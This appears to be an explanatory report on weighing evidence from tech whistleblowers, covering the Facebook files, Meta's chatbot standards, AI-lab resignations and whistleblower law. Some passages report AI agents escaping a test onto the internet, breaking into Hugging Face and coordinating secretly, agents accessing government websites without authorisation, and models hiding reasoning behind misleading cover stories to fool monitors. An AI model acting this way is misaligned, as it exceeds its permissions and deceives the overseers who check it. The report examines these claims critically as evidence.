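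Another employee blamed the method, writing that it was "just never going to make much of a dent". Facebook paid people to label 100,000 pieces of content as hateful or not, trained a classifier on the labels and let it delete posts automatically at 95% precision. This strict standard left most hate speech up, because hate speech often depends on context that was hard to assess with AI.

Facebook nevertheless decided in 2019 to rely more on AI. It cut the time human reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The Financial Times reported that it also became harder to report hate speech and to appeal decisions. The Journal concluded that the changes made the AI look more successful in Facebook's public figures than it was.

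The proactive rate goes up when a company acts on fewer user reports, even if its AI is no better. Facebook's rate rose from 38% in 2018 to 96.7% in early 2021. The AI probably did improve in those years, but readers can't tell from the public figure how much of the rise came from better AI and how much from acting on fewer user reports.

Checking complaints about hate speech had cost Facebook about $2 million a week, or $104 million a year, which was about 0.15% of its 2019 revenue. According to an internal cost report described in the Daily Dot, about three-quarters of the spending went on reacting to problems rather than looking for them. Stone said that human moderation is hard to expand and that the overall budget for fighting hate speech held steady that year. If so, Facebook moved money from reviewers to AI instead of saving it.

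The shift was riskier in languages for which Facebook had little AI. One internal report found that nearly 60% of the time spent on hate-speech training went to seven languages, and a quarter went to English alone. In India, staff wrote that much anti-Muslim content "is never flagged or actioned" because the company had no Hindi or Bengali classifiers, according to one of Haugen's complaints quoted by CBS News.

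Another internal report on India found that hate speech in Hindi and Bengali had shot up in March 2020. According to The Federal's *Unmasking of Facebook; letting problematic content slip past its radar*, Facebook's action rate in Bengali then fell "off almost completely" while users reported more posts. Action on English posts rose sharply. A company spokesperson said that many reported posts do not break the rules, and that some users do not give reviewers enough information to find the post. Those reasons account for a low action rate, but not for a sudden collapse in one language.

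Facebook had about 5 million monthly users in Afghanistan, where hate speech was the second most reported kind of abuse. It had no list of local slurs for building filters, according to *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, an Associated Press story published by MPR News. The company had also not translated its hate speech pages into Dari and Pashto, the country's main languages. An Afghan user who wanted to report a post would have struggled to find out how, which makes an action rate of 0.23% less surprising.

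Facebook often removed too much content in Arabic, the third most common language on the platform. According to one internal report, moderators flagged inoffensive posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. This most likely means that 77% of the terrorism flags the researchers examined were wrong, since it can't mean 77% of all Arabic posts. Facebook also found that it had erred in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. It told the Associated Press that it had recruited more people who knew local dialects, and that on Arabic "we still have more work to do".

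The Financial Times reported that in 2020, 87% of Facebook's budget for misinformation-detection algorithms went to the United States, where only about 10% of its daily users lived. The Washington Post, in *A whistleblower's power* (The Philadelphia Inquirer), put the US share of the company's efforts against misinformation at 84%. The two figures may measure slightly different things, and neither covers hate speech, but both suggest that Facebook prioritized the United States. Facebook replied that native speakers reviewed content in more than 70 languages.

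### The change to "meaningful social interactions"

Haugen's files also covered Facebook's recommender system, which can spread a harmful post whether or not it breaks a rule. In 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" instead of time spent on the service. Facebook counted actions between users, such as comments, reshares and likes, and ranked posts to produce more of them. The company told investors that the change put friends and family first and was meant to reduce divisive content. *SEC Complaints*, Just Security's legal analysis of Haugen's case, adds that, according to the internal documents, Facebook also made the change because people had been posting less.

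Facebook staff soon worried that the change had the opposite effect. One wrote that the more negative comments a post provoked, the more traffic its link was likely to get. European political parties complained to the company that they had to be more negative to reach people. A Polish party said its posts had gone from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative. The parties may have been glad to blame an algorithm for their own choices, but their complaints also reflected badly on them.

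Facebook's teams projected that dropping the ranking model would reduce misinformation by 30 to 50%, but the company declined to do it. In Myanmar, Facebook tried a narrower measure, demoting reshared posts if the viewer was not friends with the original author and did not follow them. It recorded a 25% fall in what staff called "viral inflammatory prevalence" and a fall of almost half in misinformation in photographs. Kissane reports that the company ended the measure after the country's election. This is stronger evidence than the projection because Facebook had actually made the change before abandoning it.

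Staff also tested recommendations with new accounts that behaved like real users. One followed verified conservative pages, including those of Fox News and Donald Trump. Facebook recommended polarising pages to it within a day and conspiracy pages within two days. It recommended QAnon, a conspiracy movement, in less than a week. Group recommendations changed more slowly and took just over a week to include conspiracies. The test showed how quickly a user with those interests could receive such recommendations, but not how many real users received or followed them.

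Lena Pietsch, Facebook's director of policy communications, replied that polarisation had been growing in the United States for decades before Facebook existed and was falling in some countries where Facebook use had increased. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Facebook caused polarisation. But the internal work was mostly about the narrower question of which posts and pages the company's systems favoured, and Facebook's staff had direct evidence on that.

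Facebook later revised the 2018 formula. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, a list of leaked documents compiled by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, includes plans for changes to the metric in 2020 and a launch notice for a change that reduced the influence of angry reactions on ranking.

### What Haugen's lawyers told the SEC

Haugen's lawyers had to turn these findings into a case about investors. In each of the original eight complaints, they compared Facebook's public statements with internal documents and argued that the difference would matter to someone deciding whether to buy the company's shares. Just Security summarises three reasons why harm to children would matter to investors: families who understood the harm might leave, reducing advertising revenue; some people would refuse to invest on ethical grounds; and others would expect stricter regulation.

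The complaint about children focuses on Zuckerberg's answer, "I don't believe so," when a member of Congress asked him in March 2021 whether the company's platforms harmed children. Internal research had found that 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said the app made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse, and 17% said it made eating problems worse. An internal document also stated that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Instagram replied that on 11 of 12 issues, girls who were struggling said the app made the problem better rather than worse.

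More girls may have answered "better" than "worse" on suicidal thoughts even if 13.5% answered "worse". The survey also recorded the girls' own views of what affected them, which can't establish cause. Zuckerberg's answer was incomplete, since his company had contrary evidence, but he gave it as a belief, which is much harder to prove false than a number.

The complaint about hate speech is more directly linked to investors. Before Facebook's 2021 annual meeting, shareholders proposed an evaluation of how the company dealt with false and divisive information. Facebook called the evaluation "unnecessary" and cited, among other things, its proactive detection rate. A shareholder who mistook that rate for the share of all hate speech Facebook caught would have had a poor basis for voting.

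Lawyers still doubted that the SEC would act. Axios' *New complaints unlikely to hobble Facebook* (2021) explained that the agency would have to prove that the statements were false or misleading, not merely unclear, that Facebook knew this, and that they mattered to investors. A commentator for Thomson Reuters who had read the redacted complaints remained sceptical that they showed securities fraud. On hate speech, for example, Facebook could point to its published definitions and to the prevalence figures, and argue that a careful investor had no excuse for misreading the proactive rate.

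The SEC told CBS News that it does not comment on whether an investigation exists. Haugen's side filed more complaints in 2022, about misinformation on climate change and Covid-19, according to Gizmodo's *The Facebook Whistleblower’s New SEC Complaints Hit Meta in the Money Bags*. No SEC charge appears to have followed from any of the complaints. The agency can share what it receives with state attorneys general, and Just Security expected private lawyers to use the complaints as a guide. US attorneys general reached a settlement with Meta over its child safety features on 26 August 2026. Hughes (2026) reported that Haugen called the settlement a great jumping-off point for regulating social media.

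### How much weight the files can bear

The Haugen files are photographs of Frances Haugen's computer screen showing more than 1,300 documents, and some are hard to read. Facebook spokeswoman Dani Lever dismissed findings from them as "based on selected documents that are mischaracterized and devoid of any context". She was disputing what the documents meant, not whether they were real.

Lever had a point about selection. As Kissane notes, Haugen's lawyers chose passages that contradicted Facebook's public statements and had no reason to quote others. Replies from colleagues who disagreed are mostly missing. The engineer who gave the 2% figure and the employee who dismissed the usual way of training classifiers were also arguing for a change in strategy, and a low number helped their case.

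Facebook employees wrote these documents for colleagues who knew the systems and could catch their mistakes. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate Facebook's problems to the public, since they did not expect the public to read their work. An unflattering number in an internal memo is therefore more credible than the same number from a critic, though less credible than one from a published study that includes its method and data.

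Small disagreements between news reports show why the full documents matter. The Journal dates the 2% memo to mid-2019 and Gizmodo dates it to September 2019, but colleagues commented on it in July, so September is probably wrong. The error in the date matters little, but the disagreement over whether Facebook's estimates count posts or views affects the central claim of a complaint.

*Academic Researchers Need Access to the Facebook Papers* (2021), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, argued that scholars should see the documents so they could tell the public where Facebook's research was and wasn't conclusive. Outsiders have since gained much of that access. Gizmodo worked with independent experts to redact and publish documents in batches. In October 2023, Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab opened FBarchive, a searchable collection of more than 800 documents, to anyone with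 a free account, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Readers can now check many quotations in context.

The files also end in May 2021, when Haugen left Meta, so they cannot establish how well the company's AI works today. Meta has since added large language models and rewritten some of its rules.

### Later leaks and Meta's rules for chatbots

Later leaks came from other insiders and concerned other decisions. The Press Herald reported that The Washington Post had obtained internal documents about a two-year Facebook project on the "worst of the worst" language on the service, most of which was directed at minority groups. The TikTok document that Bloomberg described in August 2026 recorded an experiment in which the company gave some users a safeguard and withheld it from others, and such a record is much harder to dispute than an estimate.

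In *We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents* (Pascual, 2026), Haugen told El País in June 2026 that the next big legal battle would be over the AI friends that children talk to. Reuters had already published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz on 14 August 2025, based on a leaked internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The document set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots.

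Meta's standards made it acceptable for a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and to describe a child in terms of their attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The standards included a caveat that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal or even preferable.

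Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone, still a company spokesman, said the examples were erroneous and contradicted Meta's policies, which he said prohibited content that sexualises children. He acknowledged that the company's enforcement had been inconsistent. Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to avoid discussing self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with them.

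Facebook could dismiss a Haugen memo as one employee's opinion, but Meta could not easily call the approved rules one person's mistake, because they gave specific examples and several departments had read them. If Meta's policies did prohibit such conversations, the company had two conflicting sets of rules, and the people judging its chatbots' replies were using the permissive one.

The rules establish what Meta permitted, but they are weaker evidence of what happened to children, because they don't show how many children had such conversations or how often the chatbots went further. Finding that out would require Meta's logs. Meta also declined to give Reuters the revised standards, so parents could not check the company's account of what the new rules allowed.

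## Testimony by former employees of social platforms and AI developers

Former employees may know which managers read a finding in a leaked document and what they decided next, which the document itself may not show. They can also explain how colleagues understood a figure and say who turned a proposal down, and lawyers and legislators can ask them follow-up questions.

Testimony also has weaknesses that documents do not. People forget, and they tend to remember events in ways that fit their current beliefs. Former employees usually have to leave the company's data behind, so they can describe a problem but can seldom say how common it was. Most also worked with only a few teams for a few years.

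### What a witness saw, inferred and predicted

Witnesses often mix observations, inferences and predictions, which need different checks. The researcher Alex Turner left Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in June 2026 after Google signed a Pentagon deal that he opposed. Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that he testified to the New York City Council on 5 October.

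| Kind of statement | Turner's testimony | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| What he saw | He sent Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures | The email and its attachment |
| What he inferred or heard | Two policy executives never finished evaluating the proposal, and Google signed in the meantime | The executives' own testimony or notes |
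| What he predicts | The chance of an AI takeover is "roughly one in three" | Nothing in Google's files |

The email would prove that Google's leadership had a detailed alternative before it signed, but not that the two executives neglected the proposal, since they may still have been working on it. Even if Turner is right about every event at Google, that does not make his estimate of the risk of a takeover more reliable, because the estimate depends on how AI will develop.

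The setting also affects how credible testimony is. Trial witnesses speak under oath and face cross-examination, unlike people who post on social media, and nobody can question an anonymous source in public. Because the council subpoenaed Turner and another former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, it is less likely that they came for the attention, though Kokotajlo had been criticising OpenAI in public since at least 2024.

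### Arturo Béjar's evidence against Meta

Arturo Béjar worked at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, largely on cyberbullying, and returned from 2019 to 2021 as a consultant to Instagram's wellbeing team. He went back partly because of how people had treated his teenage daughter on Instagram. In 2023 he told The Wall Street Journal about his efforts to raise concerns inside the company. He also told a Senate committee that Meta pushed content to teenagers that promoted bullying, drug abuse, eating disorders and self-harm.

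In August 2026, Béjar was a central witness for states, led by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, that had sued Meta in federal court. They alleged that Meta had broken consumer and child data protection laws and lied to the public about the risks of its services. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) covers his second day on the stand, 19 August, a week before attorneys general settled with the company.

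After Haugen's disclosure in 2021, Mark Zuckerberg wrote on Facebook that it was "just not true" that the company put profit before safety and wellbeing. Béjar, who had dealt with Zuckerberg dozens of times, testified, "Based on my experience at Meta, that is not an accurate statement."

He had seen several internal studies in which Meta asked users, including teenagers, about harmful content they had come across and the negative feelings that went with it. Surveys like these can estimate how many people had a bad experience, which prevalence cannot. Take again users who view 300 posts a day, or 2,100 a week, at a prevalence of 0.05%. If violations are spread evenly across everyone's feeds, about 65% of users see at least one in a week (1 − 0.9995²¹⁰⁰). If the violations are all concentrated in the feeds of one user in a hundred, only 1% of users see any.

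Surveys can also pick up harm that prevalence leaves out, such as unwanted private messages and runs of dieting videos that break no rule. But people misremember, and some will count a post that merely annoyed them. A high survey figure therefore doesn't prove that a low prevalence figure was false, but it does mean that prevalence is a poor guide for parents who want to know how likely a child is to have a bad experience on Instagram.

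To decide whether Meta deceived the public, a court would need to know who had read the surveys when the company made its reassuring statements. The surveys alone may not show that, which is one reason to question someone who worked with them.

Béjar also testified that features to address the risks were hard to introduce, that the company almost always chose users and revenue over safety, and that safety was "not a meaningful priority". He blamed a culture that he said Zuckerberg had created and only Zuckerberg could change. These claims are inferences from his years of work on the problem. Meta could test them by listing every safety feature its Instagram teams proposed while he was there, with each feature's expected effect on use and whether the company launched it. If Meta launched most of the features that it expected to reduce use, Béjar is wrong about its priorities.

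Meta denied the allegations. Its lawyer Paul Schmidt argued in his opening statement that the company was sensitive to the risks to teenagers, tried to address them and did not deceive the public. During cross-examination, another Meta lawyer, Brian Stekloff, asked Béjar about the quality of his colleagues and whether he had "solved" any of the risks he worked on. Béjar replied that the teams were full of qualified people he respected and that nobody had solved any of those risks.

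Meta could use that answer to argue that the problems are hard, and the states could use it to argue that managers blocked good people from solving them. To choose between these explanations, a jury would want to see features that worked in Meta's experiments but that Meta did not launch. Haugen's files contain an example from Facebook, a limit on reshared posts that the company tried in Myanmar and then ended.

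Béjar also called some of Meta's safety features "designed to fail". He gave the example of Instagram's quiet mode, which can mute notifications but only if users switch it on, and compared it to an airbag that drivers must turn on every time they get into the car. His point about optional settings is strong. If a feature halves late-night use among teenagers who switch it on, but only 4% do, overall late-night use falls by about 2%, assuming those teenagers used the app as much as the others. However, "designed to fail" is a claim about intent, which low use alone can't establish. Béjar's inside knowledge also ends in 2021, so he has to judge later features from the outside, as he has done by testing some of Instagram's tools for teenagers.

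### Sophie Zhang and the fake supporters

Sophie Zhang worked at Facebook for two years as a data scientist on the team that dealt with fake engagement, meaning likes, comments and shares that do not come from genuine users. She found networks in 25 countries that engaged in political manipulation or harassed opposition groups. Facebook fired her in September 2020. On her last day she posted a 7,800-word account of her findings on the company's internal message board, and Facebook took it down.

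One network supported Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Honduras. Zhang found that about 78% of the likes on his posts in June and July 2018 were fake. The person who managed his official page also directly controlled several hundred of the fake supporters.

Many of these supporters were Facebook Pages, which are meant for organisations, set up with human names and photographs. According to Zhang, Facebook had a team for fake accounts but none for fake Pages. The company could therefore truthfully report closing a huge number of fake accounts even though a president's fake supporters remained on the site. Readers of the published totals alone would have had little reason to ask about Pages.

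In October 2021, Zhang told a British parliamentary committee that Facebook was more reluctant to remove fake accounts if they had links to political leaders. Guy Rosen had explained that the company had limited staff and prioritized Western democracies and threats from countries such as Russia and Iran. A lack of staff would explain slow action in Honduras, but not slower action against politicians than against other people in the same country. Facebook could check this by comparing how long it took to remove similar networks with and without political links.

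Zhang thought Facebook made decisions haphazardly and worried too much about its public image, but she did not accuse it of malice. This makes her account more believable, since a witness who wanted only to damage the company would have had little reason to offer a milder explanation.

### Early disputes at OpenAI

Former employees of AI developers often warn about dangers that have not yet occurred, but one early dispute at OpenAI was about computing power, which can be measured. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than today's. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in 2024 and wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Lawfare. OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately after he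 and Ilya Sutskever left.

Leike gave no figure, but The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew's summary of its investigation, that the team received only about 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. The company had promised ten to twenty times as much. OpenAI must have had records of which teams used its chips, so it could have settled the matter by publishing the team's share each month.

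Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans at most tasks) were being "increasingly marginalized". He felt that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, had been "consolidating power" since the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, but he acknowledged that he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes. His remark about Altman and Brockman is therefore an impression, though he could have seen colleagues lose influence first-hand.

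### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

Jacob Coxon worked for three years on pretraining, when a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His resignation post on X drew over 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that neither company was acting responsibly.

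The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon's post called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company in a race would eventually have to cut corners, which is a reasonable prediction but not evidence that Anthropic had already done so.

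Colleagues could confirm one of Coxon's claims from their own experience. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear privately, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees supported his claim about fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

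Neither statement confirms that Anthropic's executives hid their fears. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had repeatedly warned in public. In February he told The New York Times that he expected something to go wrong with some company's AI system.

Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The CNN story in KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* gives his estimate as under 10%, probably because CNN misread a "greater than" sign. The Next Web, Nolan, and Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, all report it as above 10%. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. He later clarified that, according to the company's risk report, present AI has little chance of gaining that kind of power.

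Anthropic replied that it had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and risks and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Much of what Coxon said is compatible with this reply, because a company can have better safeguards than its competitors and still lack a way to control the systems it plans to build. It would be more useful to debate whether Anthropic should build those systems before it can control them.

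At the New York City Council hearing, Coxon said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. He also said, based on his work, that AI now writes most code at the companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore." Without careful checking, a mistake in the code that trains or monitors a model could weaken its safeguards without anyone noticing. Anthropic and OpenAI could use their own records to check Coxon's claim, publishing what share of AI-written changes a person reviews and how often reviewers miss a serious fault.

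Kokotajlo, now executive director of the AI Futures Project, told the council about a test in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the agents had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests, yet they coordinated in secret, and OpenAI took days to find out. He spoke as an expert rather than an eyewitness, because he had left OpenAI long before the test and relied on the company's own disclosure.

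The incident is nevertheless strong evidence that a good test score doesn't prove a model is safe. If a test can't detect a dangerous kind of behaviour, a model that behaves that way will still pass. OpenAI's results on simulated conversations with people in danger have the same limitation, though the failures would be of a different kind.

*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified, stressing their focus on safety and saying that their systems were already improving people's lives. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked them to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that she did not know and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. She added that companies should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under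 control. Menin called her answer "flippant at best", which was unfair to Dwyer's statement about training, since it gave the public a standard to hold OpenAI to.

Coxon's most alarming statements are about the future, so no document at Anthropic could confirm them. Inside knowledge of a company does not guarantee good judgement about timing. Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who in 2023 was certain that the company was months away from AI that would rapidly improve itself without human help. That forecast failed, but this does not make Coxon wrong, particularly as AI has become far more capable since then.

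### David Robinson on OpenAI's culture

David Robinson was more closely connected than Coxon to a company's published safety claims. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He also led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the policy for handling severe risks, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. He announced his resignation in The Atlantic in October 2026.

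Robinson argued that the main problem was OpenAI's culture, not a missing rule. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his essay as saying that the company moved from launch to launch too fast to be careful enough. He criticised what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale grows as the systems become more capable.

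Anyone can assess this argument without access to OpenAI's files. If a company fixes a weakness only after finding it in use, some users or bystanders will encounter it before the fix. That may be acceptable when a chatbot gives a bad recipe, but much less so when an agent can break into another company. Robinson cited the Hugging Face breach as an example. The counterargument is that tests before release can't reproduce everything real users do, so a company that waited for perfect tests might never learn about some failures. Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants works best for failures so large that even one would be unacceptable.

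OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it had paused training on its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. NewsRadio710's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) adds that the company had delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards. The delay is real evidence in OpenAI's favour because the company gave something up by waiting. It also followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to US government websites, so it fits Robinson's description of a company that improves its safeguards after a failure.

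Robinson could help most by explaining how OpenAI produced the 12 safety reports, which outsiders cannot find out for themselves. A legislator might ask him whether managers ever softened a finding, cut testing time or launched a model against his team's advice. If he answered yes to any of these and gave the date and the model's name, the public would learn more about OpenAI's safety claims than from a general judgement on its culture.

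### What Anthropic and OpenAI employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

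The sources' most specific allegation was that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story". Developers often have a model write out its reasoning step by step so that people or other AI systems can look for signs of rule-breaking. If the allegation is true, a monitor that reads only the written reasoning could approve a dangerous action. Anthropic and OpenAI could show how serious the problem is by publishing how often it happened, in which tests, and how often another method caught it.

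Other parts of the report are harder to use. Several employees felt that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, which is a judgement about other people's state of mind. One researcher warned that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which is a prediction. The sources also disagreed, as some thought the problem was fixable while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

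Seven weeks earlier, Dwyer had told the New York City Council that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could control them. The Axios report suggests that at least one of the two companies lacked such a case for its best models. It does not prove that OpenAI broke Dwyer's standard, because the company may have trained the models before she spoke, and Mills does not say which company's models were hardest to contain. Companies also run internal tests to find such failures before release.

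An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that the models were hard to control.

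More than two dozen sources are better evidence than one only if they learned of the problem separately. If 25 people heard about the same failed test at the same meeting, their accounts count as one confirmation that the test took place. Axios could have strengthened the story without naming anyone by stating how many sources had run or read the tests themselves.

### Whether leavers speak for their colleagues

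People who resign over safety are not a random sample of employees. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees think its models are dangerous, and ten of them leave and say so in public. The public will then hear only from people who think the models are dangerous, although 90% of the staff may disagree.

This objection matters when a witness describes what employees believe, as Coxon did, but very little when a witness describes an event. The number of colleagues who supported the Pentagon deal doesn't affect whether Turner sent Hassabis 25 pages.

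There is good evidence that some current employees also worry about AI's pace. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories chose to sign, so the letter can't establish what most employees think. A person can also want a slower pace without considering their employer's safety claims false.

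Nolan also cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The survey supports Coxon's claim that many people in the field take the danger seriously, but it offers much less support for his end-of-decade deadline, and it predates the systems he worked on.

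An anonymous survey of all staff at each company, run by an outside body that publishes the response rate, would largely answer this objection. The outside body could ask employees whether they believe specific public statements by their employer and whether they have seen anyone ignore a safety rule. The survey would also test Marks's remark that senior employees are the most worried.

### Money and grudges

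Many people who leave AI companies own shares in them. 爱范儿 quotes online critics of Robinson who wanted anyone who resigns on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. One joked that people find their moral compass once their families never need to work again.

Requiring disclosure of financial interests is sensible, but wealth does not make a statement false. It may simply mean that the person can afford to make it. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value by making its technology sound powerful. He still had shares in OpenAI, a competitor, but he criticised that company at least as harshly, writing that its staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

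The same rule should apply to those who defend the companies. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. Employees who said the models were under control could have had far more money at stake than Coxon did.

Grudges are a more serious concern with witnesses such as Zhang, whom Facebook fired, and Turner, who told the council that he "felt ashamed" of working at Google. Records made before the dispute best address this concern, because the witness wrote or received them without knowing how things would end. Later events can also support a claim regardless of the witness's motives. In 2019, Zhang found the ruling party in Azerbaijan using thousands of Pages to harass the opposition, and the network was still active in June 2021, nine months after Facebook fired her.

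Support from someone on good terms with the company is also valuable. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but added that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". He had an obvious reason to play down the risk and no apparent grudge, so his agreement is stronger evidence than another former employee's would be.

### How far one team's view extends

Facebook's objection that Haugen had not worked directly on many of the problems she described would apply to almost any witness. Béjar worked with Instagram's wellbeing team during his second period at Meta, and Coxon worked on training models at Anthropic for only four months. Neither could have seen every safety decision at a large company.

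How much this weakens their evidence depends on how much they claim. Béjar could testify that he had read studies of teenagers' experiences without knowing about other teams, but he needed that knowledge to conclude that Meta chose revenue over safety at almost every turn, because another team may have won arguments that his team lost. Robinson oversaw reports for 12 launches, so he was better placed than most to compare how OpenAI treated successive models.

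Witnesses from different teams can fill the gaps if they independently describe the same practice. The New York hearing came close, since Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner had worked at three companies between them and all criticised how the industry handles risk. But they spoke at the same hearing and had followed the same public debate, so some agreement was likely. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Menin invited other current and former employees to come forward, on the record or confidentially. The most useful witnesses would be people from teams that nobody has heard from yet, especially any who saw a company delay or cancel a product because of a safety finding.

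## Which disclosures the law protects

Before accepting an invitation like Menin's, an AI company employee needs to know whether the law forbids their employer from punishing them for what they say. Lawyers call a statement with this protection a protected disclosure, and they call the punishment retaliation, whether it is dismissal, a lawsuit or something subtler.

Suppose Ruth, a data scientist in California, works for a company that runs a social network and a chatbot. The company has announced that the chatbot responds safely in 95% of conversations about suicide. Ruth has internal test results showing that this is true of short conversations, but that the figure for long ones, which the announcement left out, is only 60%. If she discloses this, her legal protection depends on where she works, how she describes the problem and whom she tells.

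| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, 2002) | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders, some other federal frauds, breaches of SEC rules | A supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress |
| Dodd-Frank Act (US, 2010) | Anyone who reports to the SEC | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC, before any retaliation |
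| Labor Code, section 1102.5 (California) | Employees | Violations of law | A government agency, or someone at the company with authority over them or the problem |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Employees of certain AI developers who deal with the risk of serious incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act's transparency rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the problem |
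| Labor Law, section 740 (New York) | Employees, former employees and contractors | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU, 2019) | Workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | The company or an authority; the public under some conditions |
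| Employment Rights Act (UK, 1996) | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety and some other wrongs | The employer or a regulator; the press under stricter conditions |

### Deceiving investors

The main federal protections open to Ruth are Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron, and Dodd-Frank, which it passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that both reforms came only after a catastrophe that nobody had spoken up about.

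Sarbanes-Oxley protects Ruth only if she reasonably believes that her company is defrauding shareholders, breaking an SEC rule or committing one of a few other federal frauds. That belief is easiest to justify if executives gave investors the 95% figure as a reason to expect the chatbot business to grow, and much harder if the figure appeared only on a help page for parents. She does not have to prove the fraud, and she is protected even if the SEC never brings a case. This matters because no SEC charge appears to have followed from Haugen's complaints.

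If the company fires Ruth for her report, she has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. She can win back her job, her lost pay and her legal costs. The Supreme Court ruled in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that employees in her position don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Ruth has to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway.

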